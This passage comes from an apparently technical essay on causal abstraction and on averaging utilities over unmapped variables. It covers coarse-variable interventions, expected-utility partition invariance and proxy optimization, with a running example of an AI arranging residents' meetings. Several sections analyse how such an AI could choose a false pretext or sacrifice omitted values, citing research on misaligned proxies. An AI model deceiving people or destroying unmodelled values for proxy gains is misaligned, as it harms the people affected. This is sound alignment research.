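| Plan | Share at insurer 1 | Share at insurer 2 | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap plan A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cheap plan B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Expensive plan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A data scientist records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive and asks what choosing a cheap plan does to the chance of approval. Among customers of the first insurer with cheap plans, 80% have plan A. At the second insurer, only 20% do. The effects are therefore

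- insurer 1: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74;
- insurer 2: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The paper calculates the overall effect as 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.596. These weights match a version of the model in the appendix, where 70% of customers use the first insurer. But in the main text, each insurer has a probability of 0.5, which makes the overall effect 0.50.

### Why the graph gains an arrow

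In the detailed model, the insurer affects approval only through the plan, so the graph has arrows from insurer to plan and from plan to approval, but none from insurer to approval. If we fix the exact plan, the insurer makes no difference to approval.

If only "cheap" is fixed, the insurer still influences which cheap plan the customer gets, but the coarse variable no longer carries that information to the equation for approval. The original graph would imply the same probability of approval for both insurers, but the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.26, so the coarse graph needs an arrow from insurer to approval.

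Two other patterns add connections. If a coarsened variable has two effects, both depend on the same discarded detail, so they gain a two-headed arrow between them, which marks a hidden common cause. If the coarsened variable already shares a hidden cause with another variable, its effect gains two-headed arrows to both the coarsened variable and that other variable. Xia and Bareinboim prove that these additions are exactly the ones needed.

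Leaving out the extra arrows causes errors that more data cannot correct. In one experiment, the detailed variable was an image of a digit in a light or dark shade of red or blue. The digit influenced the colour, and a label was meant to report it. The coarse variable recorded only whether the image was light or dark. A neural network constrained by the original graph never learned the right effect of the shade on the label, however many samples it had. When the graph included the extra arrow, the network's error fell as the number of samples grew, and it was lower than that of a network that used the full images.

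### Choosing the weights

Xia and Bareinboim consider several other ways to choose among the routes. One could always assume the route with the best or worst outcome, but they doubt that anyone asking about cheap plans means that. Weighting the routes equally would be odd if one plan were far more common than the other. Weighting them by overall frequency ignores which insurer is selling the plan and gives 0.50 for both, although the first insurer mostly sells the good cheap plan.

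A more attractive option is to use the value the variable would have taken without the intervention, so a customer who would have bought plan A anyway keeps plan A. This rule doesn't cover customers who would have bought the expensive plan. It also creates a new hidden link between the plan and approval, because the reasons for the original choice now affect the outcome. In the residents example, the rule would determine which route to assume in buildings where residents would have met anyway, but not in buildings where the AI has to bring about a meeting.

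To apply the frequency-based weights to the residents, suppose that in the past nine meetings in ten came from invitations and one in ten from fines, regardless of trust. The effect of setting X to 1 is then

0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.63.

If landlords used fines mainly where residents distrusted each other, the weights should depend on trust. Xia and Bareinboim make a related adjustment in a variation on the insurance case, where the data include each customer's hospital but not the insurer, which influenced both hospital and plan. Weights based only on recorded causes would give 0.50 for customers of either hospital, so Xia and Bareinboim let the weights also depend on outside influences that the plan shares with other variables.

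Zhu and colleagues defend a similar default. They call an intervention natural if it reproduces the detailed states that usually accompany the chosen coarse value. If the detailed cause and effect have no hidden common cause, then under natural interventions the coarse cause and effect have none either. Setting the coarse cause to a value then produces the same effect that one would observe when it takes that value on its own. An analyst can use this result without knowing the detailed equations.

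This default has a good physical reason in some systems. Zhu and colleagues mention equilibrium thermodynamics, where the molecules of a gas settle into the same distribution whether somebody has measured its pressure and volume or set them. The gas restores the mixture by itself, but nothing comparable ensures that an AI will use invitations nine times out of ten.

### An AI that picks its route

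The main objection to the mixture is that its weights come from past frequencies, while an AI that plans chooses its own route. If fines are cheaper than invitations, an AI told only to produce a meeting at low cost may choose fines every time. The probability of cooperation would then be 0.45, not the 0.63 that the mixture predicts.

If pᵣ is the past frequency of route r, qᵣ is the probability that the AI uses it, and eᵣ is its effect, the mixture's prediction is off by

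Σ (qᵣ − pᵣ)eᵣ.

With fines rising from 0.1 to 1 and invitations falling from 0.9 to 0, the error is 0.9 × 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.65 = −0.18. It disappears if all routes have the same effect or if the AI uses them as often as people did. A planner has no particular reason to match people's past use, and a route people rarely used may have had little influence on the estimate for that reason.

Zhu and colleagues show how much can depend on the way a variable is set, using an example of two identical shops. Each sells two products, and its owner wants to know how total sales affect revenue. The first owner sets the total while preserving the usual mix of products. The second owner leaves sales of the first product alone and adjusts advertising for the second product until the total reaches the target. If the products sell for 10 and 2 and their sales vary equally, the first owner finds that an extra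 sale brings in 6 on average, while the second finds 2. The owners also reach different conclusions about whether a hidden common cause distorts the relation between sales and revenue, even though their shops' data were the same before they intervened.

Tsao and colleagues find the same problem in the method of instrumental variables, which economists use to estimate effects from outside sources of variation. A well-known study used the quarter of the year people were born in to estimate the effect of schooling on wages. Its estimate reflects the particular kinds of schooling that birth quarter changes. In one of Tsao and colleagues' simulations, a total has two components, with effects of 1 and 2 on the outcome. The outside source changes both equally, so the estimated effect of a one-unit increase in the total is 1.5. A policy that raises the first component by 2 and lowers the second by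 1 also increases the total by one unit, but its effect is 0. Lowering the first by 2 and raising the second by 3 has an effect of 4, and the gap between the estimated and actual effects can be arbitrarily large.

How serious this is for an AI depends on what it optimizes. If it chooses among routes by calculating cooperation in its own detailed model, it will prefer the invitation, and the mixture will have been slightly too pessimistic. The mixture is dangerous when the AI uses it to decide that a meeting is worthwhile and then chooses a route by some other standard, such as cost. Planning often separates deciding on a goal from deciding how to reach it in this way.

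The AI could replace the past frequencies with its own probabilities of using each route. The prediction would then be right, but the AI would need to know its choice of route before evaluating the meeting. It could avoid this circularity by evaluating each route separately, but that amounts to splitting the variable. Mixtures therefore seem best suited to cases where the AI doesn't control the route. If it only suggests a meeting and the landlord arranges one in the usual way, past frequencies may be a good guide.

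### Whether the effect means anything

The last option is to say that do(X = 1) has no defined effect until somebody specifies how X is set to 1. This view has a long history in statistics. Tsao and colleagues cite Donald Rubin's requirement that a treatment have the same outcome whatever mechanism assigns it, and they note that Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines called the effects of variables like total cholesterol ambiguous. Tsao and colleagues themselves argue that every causal claim about an aggregate assumes a distribution over interventions on its components, even if nobody states that distribution.

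They object only to treating an intervention as a selection of cases, not to mixtures themselves. They argue that anyone who set a total by waiting for it to take the chosen value would "mistake a sampling technique for an experimental intervention". The hidden causes of the components would remain active and could produce an apparent effect where none exists. For the residents, waiting for a meeting would give the observed probability of cooperation, 0.80, instead of the 0.65 that follows an invitation. Waiting also fails for values that never occur on their own, which are often the ones a policy aims for.

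Tsao and colleagues therefore normally require the intervention to cut the components off from all their usual causes. Xia and Bareinboim do not, so the insurer still influences which cheap plan a customer gets. That influence should remain if customers choose a cheap plan from their current insurer, but not if a regulator assigns the plans. We cannot tell from data about past customers which of these the data scientist means.

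Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) argue in *Phenomenological Causality* that even the direction of causation can depend on the available actions. Suppose X̄ is the average of X₁ and X₂, and Ȳ is the average of Y₁ and Y₂. X₁ determines Y₁, but Y₂ determines X₂. Someone who can change only X₁ and Y₁ will conclude that X̄ influences Ȳ, while someone who can change only X₂ and Y₂ will conclude that Ȳ influences X̄.

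Their everyday examples suggest the problem is common. A strict speed limit reduces traffic on a road by sending drivers elsewhere, while better public transport reduces it without crowding other roads. Someone who spends more hours exercising must spend fewer on something else, so the effect on their health depends partly on what they give up. If we treated every such effect as undefined, we could do very little ordinary planning.

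This is the main argument against calling the effect undefined and stopping there. Zhu and colleagues consider it impractical to work only with coarse variables that are free of the problem, and conclude that coarse causal claims usually need to refer to the detailed states. That seems the most reasonable position. When an effect is undefined, an AI has good reason not to give a single number, but it can still report one for each method: 0.65 for an invitation and 0.45 for fines.

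Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose a way to define which actions count as interventions on a variable. The usual definition, an action that changes only that variable and its effects, already relies on a causal model. They start instead from a set of elementary actions, and say that X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y in the case at hand, or leaves X unchanged and changes that relation.

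An invitation satisfies this definition. Each building has a rule for whether its residents cooperate with and without a meeting, and the invitation only changes whether there is a meeting. A fine can also change the rule, because residents who would have cooperated after an invitation may refuse after a fine. So a fine cannot be an elementary action if meetings are to count as a cause of cooperation. We can instead treat it as two actions combined, calling a meeting and damaging trust.

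The AI can detect that fines change the rule, even though trust is unmapped, by comparing its predictions of cooperation for the same building under both routes. But this test works only if the damage reaches a mapped variable, and it does not detect the false pretext.

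## Averaging over the unmapped variables to transfer a value

Someone who wants the residents to cooperate, but cares even more about whether they trust each other, might have the utility function U = Y + 2W, where Y is cooperation and W is trust. The partial map gives a value for Y but not for W, so the AI can't compute U.

Marginalization can remove trust from the person's causal model but not from their utility function. Vassend (2026) notes in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* that utility functions have less mathematical structure than probabilities and cannot be marginalized. The probability of cooperation is the probability of cooperation with trust plus the probability of cooperation without it. The utilities of those two cases are 3 and 1, and adding them would give cooperation a utility of 4, which is higher than its utility in either case.

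The natural alternative is to average. Call a pair of values for X and Y a mapped state. Each mapped state could be any of several full states of the person's model, so give it their expected utility:

V(x, y) = Σ P(w, d | x, y) U(x, y, w, d),

where the sum runs over all values of W and D.

Horvitz and Klein (2013), in *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization*, use this rule to simplify decision models by merging states into categories. If the probabilities within a category are unavailable, they suggest using prior probabilities or weighting all states equally. They also measure the potential loss from a merger with the utility span, which is the difference between the highest and lowest utility an action could have within the category. For U = Y + 2W, every mapped state has a span of 2, twice the value of cooperation.

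The utility function determines which distinctions matter. In one of Horvitz and Klein's examples, engineers want a rubbish-collecting robot to distinguish fewer kinds of room. When they care mostly about efficient collection, they can put classrooms, offices and hallways in one category. After complaints that the robot disrupts classes and meetings, they give more weight to keeping it unobtrusive, and hallways then belong with stairwells.

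### De Blanc's map between ontologies

De Blanc applies the same idea to an agent that replaces its whole world model. Each of his models has a finite number of hidden states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the state determines the probabilities of what the agent perceives.

His method looks for a function φ that assigns to each state s of the new model a probability distribution over the states h of the old one. Combining φ with the old utility function gives

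U_new(s) = Σ φ(h | s) U_old(h).

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc argues that two models of the same reality should resemble each other, so φ should be as close as possible to an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching that preserves structure. It should also not depend on how the states are labelled. He therefore adds a second function from old states to new ones and optimizes the two together, so that either model can simulate the other. For example, translating a new state into the old model, applying an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as applying the action in the new model. The two models should also agree about what the agent will perceive. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and minimizes the total.

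De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best φ from ten searches with random starting points matched the ends with the ends, the second new location with the second old one, and the fourth new location with the third old one. It split the middle location between the second and third old locations, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end therefore kept a utility of 1 and everywhere else got 0, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand in the second location from the left, the middle of the new corridor would have been worth about 0.5.

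With a partial map, φ can handle trust the way it handles the middle of the corridor, by assigning each mapped state a probability distribution over the possible values of W and D. This fills in the unmapped variables, so every state gets a utility.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it is too slow for large models. A partial map adds two problems. First, the method works best when translating to the other model and back recovers most of the original information, as it did in the corridor, but D cannot be recovered from X and Y. Second, the function φ gives each new state a single distribution, regardless of which action led to it.

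*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a stricter counterpart to φ, a linear function that must convert one ontology's descriptions exactly into another's. No such function of X and Y alone exists for the residents, because two buildings can have the same X and Y but different D.

### Why averages can be legitimate

Decision theory often relies on averages like these, because nobody describes the outcomes of a choice completely. Savage (1972), whose axioms are a standard foundation for maximizing expected utility, gives the example of Jones, who can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. The value of each option depends on events that this description leaves out. The convertible is worth its fragility only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and he would regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill and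 he needed the money.

Savage calls the simplified problem a small world and the complete one the grand world. A consequence in the small world is an act in the grand world, with uncertain results. Owning the convertible therefore has an expected utility, just as a mapped state does.

This simplification is safe only if it doesn't change the recommendation. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) explain in *Risk writ large* that expected utility theory is partition invariant. It gives the same results whether one divides outcomes finely or coarsely, as long as each coarse outcome gets the weighted average of the utilities of its fine outcomes. They credit this condition to the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a gamble has three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 1 and 2, so its expected utility is 1. Merging the two worst outcomes gives a utility of 0.5 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability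 1/3, and the expected utility is still 1.

Some theories of rational choice lack this property. Risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed for people who dislike risk, starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the function squares the probability, the gamble is worth

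0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9.

By the same rule, the two worst outcomes together are worth (1/2)² = 1/4. Replacing them with that value makes the whole gamble worth 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. Merging the two outcomes removes the variation between them and so changes the gamble's value. Averaging over trust therefore assumes that the person maximizes expected utility. If they are averse to risk in Buchak's sense, the AI would also need to know how the utilities vary within each mapped state.

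It also assumes that the person has a probability for every full state. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory where people cannot think through the possibilities in advance. The residents' model is small enough to think through in advance, but many real models are not.

### Averages taken from observation

The most obvious source of weights is what usually accompanies each mapped state. In the invented example, the person's model gives these averages for U = Y + 2W:

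| Meeting (X) | Cooperation (Y) | Probability of trust | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The AI now wants to know whether to call a meeting. It knows that cooperation has a probability of 0.65 if it does and 0.35 if it prevents the meeting, so it calculates

- holding the meeting: 0.65 × 2.8 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 2.10;
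- not holding it: 0.35 × 2.2 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.90.

But calling a meeting by invitation doesn't change trust, which has a probability of 0.5 either way. The true expected utilities are

- holding the meeting: 0.65 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.65;
- not holding it: 0.35 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.35.

The true advantage of the meeting is 0.30, and the AI has estimated 1.20, four times as much.

Cheryl made a similar mistake when she treated her own choice to eat a banana as evidence of a potassium deficiency. Residents who meet of their own accord usually trust each other already, but the AI calculates its averages as if its invitation had produced that trust. It used the right probabilities of cooperation after an intervention but combined them with probabilities of trust that hold only without one.

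Checking the averages against undisturbed buildings would not reveal the problem. If nobody intervenes, the four mapped states have probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, in the order of the table. The averages then give an expected utility of 1.50, which is exactly right because cooperation and trust each have a probability of 0.5.

Here the AI still prefers the better option, but it would give up too much utility to get it. If holding a meeting reduced utility by 0.5, it would be a mistake, yet the AI would choose it based on its estimate. If the person has other values, the AI can even rank the options wrongly. When the person's utility function is Y + aW, the true advantage of a meeting is 0.30 for every a, but the estimate is 0.30 + 0.45a. For example, suppose the person's utility function is U = Y − W because they want the residents to be less trusting, perhaps because swindlers are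 targeting the building. The estimate is then −0.15, so the AI would prevent a meeting that the person wants.

### Weights that depend on the intervention

Joyce's version of the averaging rule avoids this error. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, he weights the possible worlds by their probabilities on the supposition that the agent performs the act. For the residents, this means replacing the observed weights with weights under the intervention:

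V(y; do(x)) = Σ P(w, d | y, do(x)) U(x, y, w, d).

For example, if the AI calls a meeting and the residents cooperate, the probability of trust is 0.5 × 0.9/0.65, or about 0.69. The full averages are as follows.

| Meeting (X) | Cooperation (Y) | Average if X is observed | Average if X is set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.71 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.62 |

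Holding the meeting now scores 0.65 × 2.38 + 0.35 × 0.29 = 1.65, and not holding it scores 0.35 × 2.71 + 0.65 × 0.62 = 1.35, apart from rounding. This works for any utility function, because averaging over trust at each level of cooperation and then over cooperation gives the same result as averaging over both at once.

The drawback is that a mapped state no longer has a single average utility. The state in which residents met and cooperated has an average utility of 2.8 if they met on their own and 2.38 if somebody called the meeting. The ranking of states can change too. If the AI controls whether there is a meeting, cooperation without one is stronger evidence of trust than cooperation with one, because a meeting makes even distrustful residents more likely to cooperate. The AI therefore has to track how each state came about, which de Blanc's φ does not do unless the new state includes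 that history.

The choice of weights can matter even more than it does here. The encyclopedia describes a formula that takes the utility of an act and a state together and weights it by the state's ordinary probability, whatever the act. The philosopher David Lewis observed that if we group possible worlds by how good they are, this formula gives every act the same expected utility. Because the weights ignore the act, they leave out what may be its main benefit, which is making the good worlds more likely.

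Joyce's rule also needs the person's full causal model, including trust. The AI can't calculate the new weights from the reduced model of X and Y, or from data about meetings and cooperation, because the weights depend on the person's beliefs about trust. Tests on the mapped variables check those beliefs only indirectly.

### When the AI can ignore trust

Sometimes the AI can leave out an unmapped variable altogether. Two conditions are sufficient in the case of trust:

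1. The utility function is additive, which means that it has the form f(X, Y) + g(W).
2. The probability of trust is the same for every option under consideration.

The expected utility of an option is then the expected value of f(X, Y) plus the expected value of g(W). The second term is the same for every option, so it can't affect the choice. With U = Y + 2W, the AI could compare an invitation and no meeting by cooperation alone and get the correct advantage of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

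The crude weights that Horvitz and Klein suggest as a fallback would work here too. Giving trust a probability of 0.5 in every mapped state makes cooperation worth 2 and non-cooperation worth 1, so the two options score 1.65 and 1.35. These weights ignore all the evidence about trust from meetings and cooperation, yet they do better than the more informed weights from observation. This works because the utility is additive and the AI's choice doesn't affect trust.

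If a utility is additive, the AI needs only the probability of each valued thing, not of their combinations. In the encyclopedia's example, health is worth 4 and wisdom 8, and an act gives each a probability of 0.5. The act's expected utility is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, and weighting all four combinations of health and wisdom by their probabilities gives the same answer.

Fines violate the second condition, since they reduce the probability of trust to 0.1. If the AI ignored trust, fines would look slightly better than no meeting, with 0.45 against 0.35. In fact, they are much worse:

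- meeting under threat of fines: 0.45 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.65;
- no meeting: 0.35 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.35.

Weights based on do(X = 1) don't solve this, because the person's model gives trust a probability of 0.5 under that intervention. The AI might still be able to infer the damage. In the person's equation, the probability of cooperation after a meeting is 0.4 + 0.5p, where p is the probability of trust. If the AI predicts 0.45 for fines, p must be 0.1. This inference assumes that fines reduce cooperation only by reducing trust. If some residents refuse to cooperate out of anger at the landlord, the AI will overestimate the loss of trust.

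### When utilities are additive

There is less agreement about when to expect the first condition to hold. Vassend defines the conditional value of x given y as the extra value that x contributes once y is present:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

Utility is additive if this extra value doesn't depend on y. Decision theorists usually treat whether it does as a matter of taste. Vassend argues that causal knowledge should often settle the question, because values tend to interact through shared effects. Someone may value orange juice independently of their medication until they learn that the combination causes a nasty side effect.

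The proposed principle is that once we know a variable's direct effects, its conditional value should not depend on any variables other than its causes and those effects. The causal graph must be *value sufficient*, meaning it includes every shared effect of any two of its variables. If the side effect were missing from the graph, orange juice and the medication would appear to interact for no reason.

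In the residents' graph, respectful treatment (D) has no causes or effects, so the principle implies that its value is additive. The principle doesn't imply this for trust, because trust affects both meetings and cooperation, and a variable's value may depend on its direct effects. Vassend also shows how to update a utility function after an intervention. Setting X removes the arrow from trust to the meeting, so we only need to reconsider the part of the utility function that gives the value of trust. For U = Y + 2W that part is 2W, and it stays the same. The person's values therefore didn't change, and the averages in the earlier table changed because the probabilities did.

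I doubt that real values always follow this principle. Someone might think a meeting is worth having only if the organizer was honest about its purpose. The meeting and respectful treatment would then interact in that person's values without sharing an effect in the model. Vassend could reply that the graph is missing a shared effect, such as whether the residents attended voluntarily. But if one can always add an effect to explain an interaction, the principle rules out very little. It seems more useful for deciding what to ask the person than as a reason not to ask.

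### When the value of cooperation depends on trust

Suppose the person fears that residents who trust each other will use their cooperation to keep newcomers out. Cooperation is good if they don't trust each other and bad if they do, and the utility function is U = Y(1 − 3W). Cooperation is then worth 1 without trust and −2 with it. The expected utilities are

- holding the meeting: 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (−2) = −0.70;
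- not holding it: 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (−2) = −0.55.

It is better not to hold the meeting. An AI that kept only Y, the part of the utility function it could compute, would compare 0.65 with 0.35 and hold the meeting. Trust has the same probability either way, so the reversal comes entirely from the interaction.

Replacing 1 − 3W with its average of −0.5 would give −0.325 and −0.175. Both numbers are wrong, but their difference, −0.15, is right because a meeting raises the probability of cooperation by 0.3 with or without trust. If meetings worked better in trusting buildings, the difference would be wrong too.

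Savage found a general condition for when a small world gives the same answers as the grand world. Let f and g be two consequences in the small world, such as cooperation and non-cooperation, and let B be an event in it that has a positive probability. For every such f, g and B, the condition requires

E(f − g | B) = E(f − g).

The average advantage of one consequence over another must not depend on what else happens in the small world. With U = Y + 2W, cooperation is always worth 1 more than non-cooperation, so the condition holds. With U = Y(1 − 3W), the condition fails because cooperation is worth −0.5 on average, but −1.4 in buildings that meet of their own accord, where trust has a probability of 0.8, and 0.4 in buildings that don't meet.

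A milder interaction can distort what an AI learns from a person's choices without making the choices look inconsistent. Suppose U = Y(1 + W), so cooperation is worth 1.8 on average in buildings that meet on their own and 1.2 in the rest. If half of all buildings meet, the person would value an offer of cooperation in the buildings that meet at 0.9 (half of 1.8) and an offer of cooperation in the others at 0.6 (half of 1.2). Someone who valued cooperation at 1.5 everywhere and believed that 60% of buildings meet would make the same choices. An AI that assumed cooperation had a fixed value would therefore wrongly conclude that the person holds the 60% belief.

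Savage called a small world like this a pseudo-microcosm. A person's choices in it satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and the averaged utilities are correct, but the probabilities that the choices imply are not the person's own. Savage thought pseudo-microcosms were unlikely to mislead people in practice, but he was dissatisfied with his condition because he saw no way to check it without "taking the grand world much too seriously". He was more confident in cases such as lotteries, where the numbers drawn are independent of everything that determines how much someone will enjoy the prize.

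Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, rejects Savage's approach because people are usually unaware of the distinctions that a small world leaves out, rather than neglecting them. A partial map is an easier case in this respect because the distinction between trust and distrust is already in the person's model. That model plays the role of the grand world, so somebody with access to it can check the condition directly. Modica's point still applies to anything in the AI's model that the person has never thought about.

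*Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (Bordley and Hazen, 1992) shows that Savage's axioms imply that people should maximize expected utility within a small world only if its gambles are independent of those in other small worlds. If the gambles are correlated, the axioms imply a nonlinear rule. Special cases of this rule include several models that other researchers had proposed to describe departures from expected utility, such as one based on disappointment and one based on the mean and variance of the outcomes.

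The example of the residents shows why this happens. Suppose one policy produces cooperation in exactly the half of buildings where people trust each other, and another produces it in exactly the other half. Both policies give cooperation a probability of 0.5, but with U = Y(1 − 3W), the first is worth −1 and the second 0.5. No fixed utility for cooperation can give both values. Someone who saw only the mapped variables might conclude that the person was irrational, even though the person was maximizing an expected utility that depends on an unmapped variable.

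### The false pretext

Now suppose the person cares about respectful treatment instead of trust and has U = Y + 2D. This utility function is additive, and D affects nothing else in the model. Observed and interventional weights agree because D has probability 0.5 whether or not there is a meeting and whether or not the residents cooperate. So averaging should work well, and it does for an invitation.

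| Option | Probability of cooperation | Probability of respectful treatment | True expected utility | Estimate from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| False pretext | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| No meeting | 0.35 | 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

The false pretext is the worst of the three options, but the AI estimates that it is as good as the best one. If lying were even slightly easier than writing an honest invitation, the AI would lie.

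Because D is unmapped, the AI translates the pretext as do(X = 1), and the person's model then assigns D its usual probability. The second condition for ignoring a variable fails, as it does for trust under fines. Here, though, the AI has no drop in cooperation from which to infer the damage.

Because the pretext changes only D, the reduced causal model stays exact and no test on the mapped variables can reveal the error. Replacing the average with another rule that uses only the distribution of X and Y wouldn't help, because any such rule must give both routes the same score. Their true utilities differ by 1.00, so that score must be wrong by at least 0.50 for at least one of them.

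The utility span is 2 in every mapped state, so the AI can at least know that its calculation omits something important to the person. The AI's own model also distinguishes a lie from an invitation. To average correctly, the AI would need the probability of respectful treatment for each route separately, but neither the partial map nor the person's prediction for do(X = 1) provides this.

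## Choosing when the unmapped variables cannot be averaged over

An AI that averages over respectful treatment (D) gives a false pretext the same score as an honest invitation. It could instead leave D out of the utility function and maximize the rest, which does no harm as long as its actions don't affect D. But a capable AI that ignores something people value may sacrifice it for even a small gain elsewhere.

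### What happens to a value the AI omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state of the world as a list of numerical attributes. The person's utility U increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The AI gradually changes the world to maximize a proxy, a substitute utility function that depends on only some of the attributes, until the proxy is as high as it can be.

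If this process settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. Otherwise the AI could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

In the paper's example, a system ranks posts for users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. An AI that maximizes only revenue plus engagement shifts resources towards those two. Utility can rise to 20 along the way, when all four attributes are at 5, but the AI continues because revenue plus engagement can still increase. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being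 at 0, for a utility of about 14.1.

How bad things get depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any such proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level u, provided an omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough, if and only if the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact for every u. Here, this means that the set doesn't extend infinitely in any direction. If the world changes far enough in any one direction, the result is either infeasible or worse than u. This tends to be true when an attribute matters less, relative to its cost, the more of it there already is.

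*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't imply that utility falls with the actual lower bounds. Suppose utility is x + y, neither x nor y can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. An AI that maximizes only x ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, so utility falls if it started from x = y = 3 but rises if it started from x = y = 2. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest possible value, although omitting variables can do harm with those functions too.

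Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present state. When this condition holds, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than doing nothing.

With U = Y + 2D, where Y is cooperation, Actual Balance holds in any building where the residents currently receive respectful treatment, because utility there is at least 2 and no state with D = 0 exceeds 1. With U = Y + 0.5D, it can fail, because gaining cooperation may make up for losing respect. The proof that omitted attributes end up at their minimum relies on lowering them gradually, so it doesn't cover variables that are either 0 or 1. But D could still end up at 0. If an honest invitation takes longer to write than a lie, an AI that ignores D will lie and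 use the time it saves to get more residents to cooperate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes how language models can similarly learn a policy that is optimal for an incomplete reward but not for the reward their developers intended.

Even a proxy that omits nothing can go badly wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers proxies that increase with every attribute the person values but weigh the attributes differently. If the feasible attribute values are bounded, then for any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some such proxy leads a sufficiently powerful optimizer to that state, however little the person values it. For example, an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction might still sacrifice satisfaction completely. Mapping trust and respect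 would therefore not be enough if the AI weighed them wrongly. Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a proxy with a modest amount of information can improve on the present. This suggests that a partial map might be good enough for a weak adviser but not for a powerful agent.

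### Bounds instead of averages

An AI that knows nothing about D can still calculate upper and lower limits on each option's expected utility. With U = Y + 2D, the expected utility of an option is P(Y = 1) + 2P(D = 1), and P(D = 1) is between 0 and 1. The expected utility is therefore between 0.65 and 2.65 for holding the meeting, and between 0.35 and 2.35 for not holding it.

The two ranges overlap, so the AI needs a rule for choosing between the options. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. An option's regret is how much the person would lose by not having chosen the other option, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. For example, the largest regret of holding the meeting is 2.35 − 0.65 = 1.70.

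| What the AI knows about D | Option | Range of expected utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Meeting | 0.65 to 2.65 | 1.70 |
| | No meeting | 0.35 to 2.35 | 2.30 |
| P(D = 1) is 0.5 without a meeting | Meeting | 0.65 to 2.65 | 0.70 |
| | No meeting | 1.35 | 1.30 |

If the AI knows nothing about D, maximin and minimax regret both recommend the meeting. If the AI knows that leaving the residents alone keeps the probability of respectful treatment at 0.5, minimax regret still recommends the meeting, but maximin recommends no meeting, because the worst case is 1.35 without the meeting and 0.65 with it.

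Maximin tends strongly towards inaction. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the AI might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. Switching the AI off immediately therefore has the best worst case, but the person then gains nothing from the AI.

Minimax regret is less cautious. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) found that it produced much lower actual regret than maximin in experiments. But it also depends on extreme cases. In the second half of the table, it selects the meeting only because a meeting might raise the probability of respectful treatment to 1, which the AI has no particular reason to expect.

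The recommendation can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose we add to the second half of the table an untried option whose utility could be anything from 0 to 3. The largest regret is now 2.35 for the meeting, 1.65 for no meeting and 2.65 for the new option. Minimax regret therefore switches from the meeting to no meeting, even though it ranks the new option last.

Both rules go wrong here because the ranges are so wide that they allow the probability of respectful treatment to be 0 with a meeting and 1 without one. If a meeting has no effect on D, holding one is better by exactly 0.30 whatever that probability is, even though the ranges overlap almost completely.

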